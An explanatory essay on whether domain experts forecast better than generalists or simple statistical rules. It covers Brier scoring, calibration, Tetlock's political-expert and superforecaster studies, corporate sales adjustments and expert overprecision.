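# When adding experts makes an organization's predictions worse

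## How forecasts are scored and who counts as an expert

Organizations routinely ask specialists about the future. A health ministry asks epidemiologists how large the winter outbreak will be, a utility asks its engineers when a reactor will come online, and an AI company asks its researchers whether the next model could help somebody build a weapon. Researchers have long checked such predictions against events, first in weather forecasting and later in politics, medicine and technology. In these checks, specialists often do no better than well-informed outsiders or a simple statistical rule, and sometimes they do worse. Hiring more experts might therefore make a team's predictions worse. Testing this requires a definition of "expert" that does not assume accuracy and a scoring method that forecasters cannot game.

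### Experts, generalists and insiders

A domain expert is someone whose training or work is in the subject of the forecast. A virologist, for example, is a domain expert on outbreaks but not on elections. The definition leaves out accuracy because if "expert" meant "person who predicts well", it would be true by definition that experts predict well.

People recognize experts by their qualifications, track record and experience, which are unreliable guides. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) had 123 life-science professionals in six workshops rate one another's expertise, then asked each group five to ten factual questions from its own field. The ratings agreed closely with how people rated themselves, even when colleagues had met only through a one-minute introduction, but they did not significantly correlate with accuracy in any workshop. This is far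 from proof that standing is worthless, because the groups had only 13 to 25 members and, after discussion, five of the six correlations were in the expected direction, with higher-rated people giving more accurate answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 people, most of whom had advised on the Great Barrier Reef, also found no clear difference in accuracy by title, employer or age. But the 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report judged their own uncertainty somewhat better than the rest.

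A generalist forecaster makes predictions across many subjects without special training in them. A superforecaster is a generalist whom researchers have selected for high measured accuracy in past tournaments. The label comes from a series of geopolitical contests that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. After the first year, the winning research group put the top 2% of its forecasters in five elite teams (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these forecasters stayed accurate two years running, whereas people who had only been lucky would have fallen back toward the average.

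Generalists can be well educated and knowledgeable. Everyone in that tournament had at least a bachelor's degree, almost two thirds had postgraduate training, and those who knew more about politics forecast better. The meaning of "expert" also varies. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses "forecasting experts" for professionals hired to forecast, who would count as generalists under the definitions above.

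An insider is a domain expert who works for the organization whose product or plant is being judged, such as the reactor engineer at the utility or the researcher at the AI company. Insiders may know things that an equally trained outsider cannot find out, and they have a stake in the answer.

### The Brier score

Most of the studies ahead grade forecasts with a rule from the US Weather Bureau. Its author, Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing whatever would earn a good grade instead of what they believed. His remedy was to have them state probabilities and to penalize the squared error. In the form now standard, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, sets out, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* receives

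(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of these penalties over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who says 50% every time gets exactly 0.25.

Brier's original version added the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and some researchers still use it. For yes-or-no questions, halving the original score converts it to the modern scale. In an example from Mellers and colleagues, a forecaster who puts 75% on an outcome that then occurs scores 0.125 on the original scale, which is 0.0625 on the modern one.

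Suppose two people each answer ten yes-or-no questions and get seven right. One always claims 95% confidence in their answer, and the other always claims 70%.

| Stated confidence | Penalty for each of 7 hits | Penalty for each of 3 misses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% (a coin) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who says 95% knows as much as the person who says 70%, but scores worse than a coin flip. The three confident misses add about 2.7 penalty points in total, which the seven nearly perfect hits cannot offset. The worse score is due entirely to overconfidence, which means stating probabilities too extreme for one's accuracy.

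A little algebra shows how general this is. If someone is right a share *a* of the time and always claims confidence *c*, the score works out to

*a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)²

The first term depends only on how often the person is right. The second is the square of the gap between that rate and the person's stated confidence. For someone who is right 70% of the time, claiming 95% makes the gap 0.25 and adds 0.0625 to the penalty, while claiming 70% adds nothing. If that person claims more than 90%, they will score worse than the coin. Forecasters also can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. If *a* is the forecaster's real belief, the expected penalty is smallest when the stated number *c* equals *a*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" by writing down only zeros and ones without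 the skill to back them.

Ten questions are far too few for a reliable comparison of scores. If nine of the favored answers had come true, the person who says 95% would have won, scoring 0.0925 against 0.13. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) derives an upper limit on the standard deviation of the chance difference between two people's scores. The limit is the typical difference between their stated probabilities divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the two people above favor the same answers, the limit is 0.25/√10, or about 0.08, which is more than the 0.0625 gap between their scores. Lowering the limit to half that gap takes 64 questions.

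Questions also differ in difficulty, so a person who picks easy ones will look skilled. Careful studies therefore compare people question by question. Mellers and colleagues standardized scores within each question, and *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) similarly credits forecasters for beating others on the same question.

### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can be good at one but poor at the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

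In a run of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper, the forecasters were poorly calibrated: when they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Yet rain became steadily more frequent as the forecast probability rose, so they could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, which is called discrimination. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is perfectly calibrated over time, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. In a smaller set of ten forecasts where it rained three times, a constant 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better. The Weather Bureau's actual forecasts scored 0.095 because they discriminated between occasions.

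The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose weather scientists maintain a guide to these measures, adds that an accurate forecast is not necessarily valuable. For example, clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season are easy to predict, but the prediction helps almost nobody.

In *Superforecasters*, Karvetski (2021) measured both abilities in superforecasters and in members of the public on an open forecasting site. The paper comes from Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. Across 108 questions, superforecasters' stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 1.4 percentage points on average, against 6.8 points for the public. When the public forecasters gave an event almost no chance (0.4% on average), it happened 6.5% of the time. On a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is random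 guessing and 1 is perfect, the superforecasters reached 0.950 and the public 0.867. The public forecasters were therefore fairly good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but noticeably overconfident.

An organization that keeps records can correct for a forecaster's poor calibration. If events the forecaster calls 95% likely happen only 70% of the time, others can read "95%" as 70%. This kind of adjustment doesn't help if the forecaster gives no higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

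### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters can also differ in whether they take the inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case, or the outside view, which means starting from how often similar things have happened.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells the story behind the terms. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down privately how much longer the draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's specialist in curriculum development, how comparable teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average, and it went on to take another eight years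 to finish the book.

Fox was the domain expert and the only person in the room with the relevant statistics. Yet his own estimate had fallen within the optimistic range, because he had not connected the other teams' history with his own team's future until Kahneman asked. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that this failure is a general source of over-optimistic plans. One anecdote cannot establish that, and Kahneman calls the near-perfect match between the base rate and the outcome a fluke.

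The outside view also requires a set of similar past cases, and for something new there may be none. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use the phrase for trend extrapolation, deference to crowds, and even the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. These methods may have merits, but they get their prestige from being grouped with reference classes, meaning actual counts of similar cases, so the term "outside view" is best kept for those counts.

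### Three claims about experts

People discussing expert forecasting often confuse three claims: that experts forecast no better than other people, that experts forecast worse, and that adding experts to a team makes the team's forecast worse. Each could be true while the others are false.

A study can show that experts predict no better than other people only if it asks both groups the same questions at the same time, with enough questions to detect a difference that matters. It also has to specify who the other people are, because the same experts may do no better than one group and much better than another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions on threats to humanity from 169 domain experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025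 and reports nearly identical results for superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but taken individually, neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat an algorithm that predicted no change.

To show that experts forecast worse, a study must find that they score worse by more than chance would explain. It should also identify which ability is at fault, since experts can score worse without knowing less. Suppose an expert favors the right answer 15 times out of 20 and always says 95%, while a generalist favors it 14 times and always says 70%. The expert's Brier score is 0.2275 and the generalist's is 0.21, where lower is better. The expert scores worse despite being right more often, because 95% overstates a 75% success rate.

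Testing the claim about teams requires a study that varies the number of experts per team, preferably at random, while holding team size and working methods fixed. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts scored people individually, so it can't test this claim. Mellers and colleagues came closer by randomly assigning people to work alone or in teams of about 15. They also trained some of them in probabilistic reasoning, and both teamwork and training were associated with better accuracy. But they did not assign the number of experts per team, and the finding that politically knowledgeable people forecast better applies to individuals. Individual scores can't show how a team will perform, because a less accurate person can still improve an average by making different mistakes from everyone else. The claim about teams is therefore the least tested, although it bears most directly on hiring,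 and it rests mainly on indirect evidence about how groups form and combine their judgments.

### Two kinds of pessimism

"Pessimistic" causes similar confusion because an expert can be pessimistic about progress without being pessimistic about danger, or the reverse. Pessimism about progress means expecting a technology to advance more slowly than it does, and pessimism about danger means giving harm a higher probability than the evidence supports.

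On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions in the 2022 tournament, domain experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters much more so. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the domain experts were gloomier than the superforecasters about danger, above all about long-run threats from AI. Nobody can yet say whether those forecasts were too gloomy, since the events in question lie decades off. Neither group underestimated progress in every field, as both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

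A forecast of harm from a future technology is roughly the probability that the technology arrives by some date, multiplied by the probability that it does harm if it arrives. Suppose two people agree that a certain AI capability would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. One thinks the capability has a 50% chance of existing by that date, which makes the risk 10%. The other thinks it has a 10% chance, which makes the risk 2%. Their risk estimates differ only because the second person thinks the capability is less likely to arrive in time. If that person has underestimated the chance of it arriving, they have also underestimated the risk of disaster.

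## What tournaments and company forecasts show about expert accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock described the best-known test of expert forecasting in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over almost 20 years, he asked 284 specialists in fields such as political science, economics and journalism to predict political and economic events. Other researchers have since tested intelligence analysts, social scientists and planners who forecast company sales.

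### Tetlock's political experts

*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, describes the method. Each question offered three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election, or economic growth might be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field.

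Summaries of the study put the number of predictions at either about 28,000 or 82,361, the figure used in a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book. Each answer consisted of three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450, so both totals probably describe the same answers, with the larger one counting each probability separately. The smaller total is the better guide to how much evidence there is, because the three probabilities must add up to 100% and the third therefore follows from the other two. That total works out to about 97 answers per person.

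Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimp that gives every outcome a one-third chance. The experts barely beat it, and about 15% of the events they had given little or no chance happened. But an overconfident expert can lose to the chimp despite knowing a good deal. If the Brier score, where lower is better, is averaged over the three outcomes, the chimp always gets 0.22. An expert who puts 80% on one outcome and 10% on each of the others gets 0.02 when right and 0.49 when wrong. To beat the chimp, that expert has to pick the right outcome about 57% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking. The economist Bryan Caplan has also objected that the questions were hard and the answer options narrow, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as the economy growing by a million percent.

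The experts did far better than Berkeley undergraduates but worse than simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue. More elaborate statistical models did better than the simple rules. People forecasting in their own specialty did about as well as people forecasting outside it.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of the evidence by the research consultancy Arb, notes that the outsiders in that last finding, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes", also had PhDs and were working outside their precise area. Retellings often wrongly present the finding as a victory for amateurs. The book supports only the narrower claim that specialists in one region or topic forecast it no better than similarly educated specialists in another. Tetlock has since complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts performed.

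### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that experts' years of experience were a poor predictor of how well they would forecast, and that their style of thinking was a better one. He borrowed terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling some experts hedgehogs, because they knew one big thing and applied it everywhere, and others foxes, because they knew many small things and distrusted grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs.

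In *Expert Political Judgment*, the worst forecasts came from hedgehogs predicting the distant future in their own specialty. One likely reason is that a person with a favorite theory can use extra knowledge to defend it. Hedgehogs also predicted too much change, according to Steve LeCompte's review of the book, which helps explain why they lost to rules that predicted more of the same.

Foxes also learned faster. When an event surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount their own earlier statements implied they should. Hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. Many hedgehogs defended their wrong forecasts as nearly right, or as mistakes on the side of caution. The gap between the two groups remained after Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for these defenses.

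Foxes had their own weakness, which was overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. In one exercise Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into many scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among the foxes, because each vivid scenario seemed plausible by itself. Even after the foxes scaled their probabilities down to total 1, their forecasts were only as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

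Averaging forecasts helped Tetlock's hedgehogs more than his foxes. The hedgehogs' average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. The two averages were about equally accurate. The hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so their extreme errors partly canceled out. A department whose hedgehogs all believe the same theory would not get that benefit.

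Nobody assigned these people a thinking style, so the difference in accuracy could partly reflect something else about them. Hedgehogs trained to talk like foxes might therefore not become as accurate as foxes.

### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%

Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, produced an even more widely repeated claim, that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. The project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat four other research teams in the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and that the organizers chose ones to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius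 made the 30% claim in November 2013, and Karvetski repeated it in 2021, putting the advantage at over 30%.

These analysts used a prediction market that the US government opened on a classified network in 2010. People in such a market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar sells for 60 cents, traders think the event has roughly a 60% chance. This market used points instead of money, and about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

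Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, and colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15 and the analysts' market had 0.23, so the project's error was 34.7% smaller. Ignatius must have had other or earlier data, because fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared.

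The project's best method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants with those of a few dozen superforecasters, so these data do not compare superforecasters alone with analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment Inc, have confirmed that the method used both groups and conceded that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of who made the forecasts from the effect of how the researchers combined them. The project's method gave more weight to people with good track records and relevant expertise, then pushed the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%, while the analysts' market did neither. As technicalities and colleagues point out, when the project's volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the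 volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues had also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. Much of the 34.7% may therefore be due to the method, but no public study has tested this by applying the same method to analysts' forecasts.

It is also unclear how many analysts were forecasting within their own specialty, because they chose which questions to answer. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the Arb review, suggested that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the ruble for fun. If so, the market was partly a test of generalists with security clearances.

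In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own market, and Good Judgment found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and that of the pooled method that had beaten the analysts a year earlier. Good Judgment's fallback argument is that superforecasters would therefore have beaten the analysts' market too. This is plausible, but the two comparisons come from different years, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

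The forecasts in analysts' ordinary reports look more accurate than the 30% story implies. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) covers 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. In 2,013 of them, the analysts used phrases such as "likely" that the researchers could convert to numerical probabilities. These forecasts had very good calibration and discrimination. Their main fault was underconfidence, with probabilities too close to 50%. So overconfidence, though common among experts, is not universal.

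It is harder to say whether analysts forecast more accurately in reports or in a prediction market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, had readers turn the wording of 41 intelligence reports into probabilities, and found the market more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objected that analysts who join a market are volunteers who may be unusually good with numbers. The readers' scores also ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 for the same reports, and the readers who made the reports look accurate were those who forecast well themselves, so the 2018 study may have measured the readers' skill as much as the analysts'.

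A fair comparison would use equally large crowds of generalists and domain experts and combine each crowd's forecasts in the same way. Technicalities and colleagues found only one study that did this, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, in which the generalists had an advantage of about 3%. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

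### Social scientists in the first pandemic year

Most of Tetlock's questions were about whether something would happen. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a study in which social scientists predicted how much things would change. The organizers gave teams 39 months of US data on 12 topics, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. In the first round, 86 teams predicted monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months later, the organizers supplied newer data, and 120 teams made or updated forecasts. The study also gave 802 members of the public the same data and questions as the first-round teams.

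To compare topics measured on different scales, the researchers divided each forecast's average error by the average error of a simple rule on the historical data. The rule was that next month will be the same as this month. If a measure moved two points a month on average and a team's forecasts missed by an average of six, the team would score 3. Any score above 1 is worse than the rule.

In the first round, the scientists' average score was worse than 1 on nine of the 12 topics. The comparison was unfair to them because they were predicting up to a year ahead during the pandemic, while the rule was tested on predictions only one month ahead in the calm years before it.

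The researchers also tested three simple methods under the same conditions as the scientists: the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which projects the series forward in steps like those it has taken in the past. The scientists beat all three methods on one of 12 topics in the first round and on five in the second. This is a strict test, since nobody knew beforehand which method would do best. The scientists beat the average of the three methods on three topics in the first round and on seven in the second.

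Overall, the scientists and the public did not differ significantly in accuracy. The scientists were significantly more accurate on four topics (life satisfaction, polarization and two measures of gender bias), but in a stricter analysis, the evidence of an advantage was substantial only for life satisfaction.

Teams with a member who had published research on the topic made more accurate forecasts than teams without one, but the effect was very small, accounting for about 0.7% of the variation in accuracy. Previous experience in forecasting tournaments accounted for about 1%. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

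Method seems to have mattered more. Roughly half the teams relied on theory or intuition instead of modeling the data they had received, and in the first round these teams did no better than the public. The teams that used the data were more accurate than the public in that round. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones.

Fresh information also helped. Teams that took part in both rounds had an average error of 2.54 in their original forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021, and 1.99 in their later forecasts for the same months. The improvement probably came from having pandemic data rather than from practice, because teams that joined in the second round did just as well as teams revising earlier work.

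The researchers acknowledge that the first year of a pandemic was an unusual time to test theories from calmer decades, and that scientists might do better in normal conditions. But a government that consulted scientists in May 2020 would have needed forecasts for that year.

### Conflicts and experiments

Expertise helped even less in Green and Armstrong's *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007). They described eight real disputes, such as wars and labor negotiations, and asked people to choose from a list what the parties had decided. Experts were right in 32% of their 106 forecasts and novices in 29% of their 169. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Experts with long experience did no better than those with less.

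With samples that small, the three-point gap between experts and novices has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The results rule out the large advantage that people who consult experts probably expect, but not a modest one. The experts also relied on unaided judgment, without models or a systematic search for similar conflicts.

Academics did better at predicting an experiment. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) paid online workers to press two keys repeatedly under different incentives, such as a higher rate per press or a donation to charity. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how much the workers would do under 15 of these schemes. As a group, the experts' predictions were closer to the actual results than nonexperts' were, but the experts were no better at ranking the schemes. Asking a professor would therefore have helped a manager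 estimate how much a scheme would achieve, but not choose the best one.

Academic rank, citations and field were unrelated to accuracy, so choosing the most eminent professor would not have helped. But the average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

### When staff adjust a statistical forecast

Every month, companies use software to predict each product's sales from past sales, and a planner who knows the business then raises or lowers the forecast. The planner may know about a coming promotion or a lost customer that past sales don't reflect.

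An adjustment reduces the error only if actual sales end up closer to the new forecast than to the old one. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 units, and the planner raises the forecast to 1,400 because they expect a promotion to add 400. If the promotion really adds 150, sales will be 1,150, and the planner will have increased the error from 150 units to 250, despite being right that sales would rise. In general, an adjustment in the right direction makes the forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as it should have been.

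Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies for *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). In three of the four, planners' adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Planners probably make large adjustments when they have specific information, and small ones when they are tinkering or reacting to random changes in last month's sales.

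Planners who lowered a forecast were much more likely to improve it than planners who raised one, and upward changes were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of general optimism. Sales staff may also treat a forecast as a target, in which case the number partly reflects what the company hopes to sell.

Other companies have had less success. Franses and Legerstee (2010) studied a pharmaceutical company and found that forecasts adjusted by managers were at best about as accurate as the statistical model's and often less accurate. Earlier, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) gave the model's forecast and the manager's equal weight in five business settings. The average was more accurate than either alone, so the managers did know something useful but were giving it too much weight.

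### Specialists on nuclear weapons and borders

The clearest evidence that specialists can beat well-educated generalists comes from Tetlock himself. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups to make predictions up to 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the predictions in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. One set of questions was about whether countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil would openly become nuclear powers, and the other was about changes to national borders, including secessions.

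The researchers split each Brier score into parts, one of which, called resolution, measures discrimination (higher is better).

| Questions | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, others | Resolution, specialists | Resolution, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.033 | 0.038 |

In forecasts about nuclear weapons, the specialists had about 40% less error than the others and twice the resolution. Calibration was almost identical, so the specialists did better because they were better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. In forecasts about borders, the specialists did slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

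Specialists and non-specialists both overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that specialists would exaggerate the risks that made their own field important.

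These results rest on very little data. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 classified themselves as nuclear specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) openly became nuclear powers, so a different outcome in one or two of them could have changed the scores considerably.

A single event could also have reversed the ranking on a related question. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack occurred, and the specialists scored better. If one had occurred, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. For rare disasters, a good record so far may mean that a forecaster judged the risk well, or only that the disaster hasn't happened yet.

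Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists had firmer knowledge to work with. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable account of why borders change. One specialist wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them, and singled out South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. Judging by the forecasts, other specialists shared this view and outsiders did not.

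### When expertise improves a forecast

These studies' results differ partly because they compare experts with different alternatives. Economists predicted far better than the public in a study by Grewenig and colleagues (March 2026), and Tetlock's experts easily beat undergraduates. But an organization deciding whether to hire a specialist usually has better alternatives than a random member of the public, such as a well-read generalist or a trend line, and specialists have a much weaker record against these.

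Specialists did best when they had specific knowledge of the case that other people lacked and the statistical model did not include, and when that knowledge bore fairly directly on the outcome. A weapons program takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognize. A sales planner may know that a large customer has just left. Specialists on borders also knew a great deal, but little of it helped them predict which disputes would end in a new border.

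Even useful knowledge can make a forecast worse if the forecaster gives it too much weight. Sales planners raised forecasts too far, and hedgehogs, the experts who explain events with one big theory, kept believing it after events had gone against it. In the Forecasting Collaborative, scientists predicted better than the public when they used the historical data, but not when they relied on theory alone. The safest way to use a specialist is therefore to start with a simple statistical forecast, ask what the specialist knows that the forecast leaves out, and record whether the resulting changes help.

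Among these studies, the Forecasting Collaborative came closest to testing whether adding a specialist helps a team. But its teams formed themselves and chose their own topics, so the specialist may not be why some did slightly better.

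## How expertise makes people and boards overconfident

Specialists often state their forecasts with too much certainty, partly because people use extra knowledge to be more precise as well as more accurate. Psychologists call this excess certainty overprecision, which Soll, Palley and colleagues define in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* as putting too much probability close to one's favored answer, given how accurate one is. It shows up when someone gives ranges for unknown numbers and the true values keep falling outside them.

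### Better guesses and narrower ranges

In 2002, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions (*Overconfidence in interval estimates*, 2008). Half the questions were about the university, such as what percentage of its students came from San Diego, and half were about the technology industry, such as what percentage of American households had an internet connection. For each question, participants gave a low and a high number, aiming to be 90% sure that the truth lay between them. Every participant was an expert on one half of the questions and a novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the two groups could not be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

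On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Both groups fell far short of 90%. The experts knew more, in that the middle of their ranges was closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two differences canceled out.

In a hypothetical example, a novice gives a range for each of five questions, and the midpoints miss the truth by 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 percentage points. An expert's midpoints miss by half as much.

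| | Distance from the middle to the truth | Range extends to either side | Ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4, 12, 20, 28, 36 | 16 | 2 of 5 |
| Expert, same width | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | 16 | 4 of 5 |
| Expert, half the width | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | 8 | 2 of 5 |

An expert whose ranges were as wide as a novice's would capture the truth twice as often. Instead, the expert halves the width, which makes the ranges more precise but no more likely than the novice's to contain the truth. If errors follow a bell curve, someone whose ranges contain the truth 44% of the time would need to make them about 2.8 times as wide to reach 90%.

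Few people would do that willingly, because very wide ranges are not much use. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second estimate is right, but many people would still prefer the first. A client can see at once how precise an estimate is but may wait years to learn whether the range contained the truth, so specialists get credit for precision long before anyone can blame them for a miss.

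The results differed slightly for questions that asked for a quantity, such as a company's revenue. The experts' ranges were again better centered but no narrower, and they contained the truth 43% of the time, against 36% for the novices. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students had trouble making their ranges wide enough for the industry questions, where the average answer was over 27 billion, but they did not test this.

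Knowledge did not make people more overconfident in this experiment, and may have made them slightly less so. But the participants were estimating existing facts, not forecasting, and few made such estimates at work. The earlier research that McKenzie and colleagues review is mixed. Professionals and well-informed amateurs who forecast exchange rates were equally overconfident, but graduate students in finance were more overconfident about stock prices than undergraduates. Auditors did much better, with 98% ranges for account balances that contained the true value 93% of the time. But the researchers had first given them detailed training in probability, so their accounting expertise may not be the reason.

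Other people don't expect experts to be this overconfident. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected novices' ranges to contain the truth 48% of the time, which was close, and experts' ranges to contain it 75% of the time, which was far too high. They made the same mistake about fellow students answering questions about their own university. A specialist will probably give a manager a more accurate best guess than a novice would, but the specialist's range may not be more reliable.

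### Economists and finance chiefs

Professional economic forecasters answer similar questions for a living and soon find out whether they were right. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a US survey, they assign probabilities to ranges for inflation, growth and other figures. Campbell and Moore analyzed 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that the researchers found little sign of optimism, so wishful thinking does not explain the overconfidence.

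On Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, the economist Marco Del Negro and his coauthors reached a milder conclusion from the same survey. They compared the uncertainty that forecasters reported between 1982 and 2022 with the size of their errors. The two matched on average for short-run forecasts, but forecasters were overconfident when predicting more than a year ahead. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) attributes this long-run overconfidence to underestimating how much conditions can change. The two analyses of the survey use different measures, and an average can look right when some forecasters are too sure and others not sure enough. Both find overconfidence in long-range forecasts, for which organizations tend to want an expert's opinion.

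Company finance chiefs are overconfident when they forecast the stock market. In a Duke University survey, they predict the S&P 500 stock index's return over the next year and give a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing it. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues examined 14,800 of these forecasts in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020). Predicted and actual returns both averaged 5.0%, but the ranges contained the actual return only 31.5% of the time. The ranges averaged 14.3 percentage points wide, while a range covering the middle 80% of annual returns since 1950 would have been 40.6 points wide.

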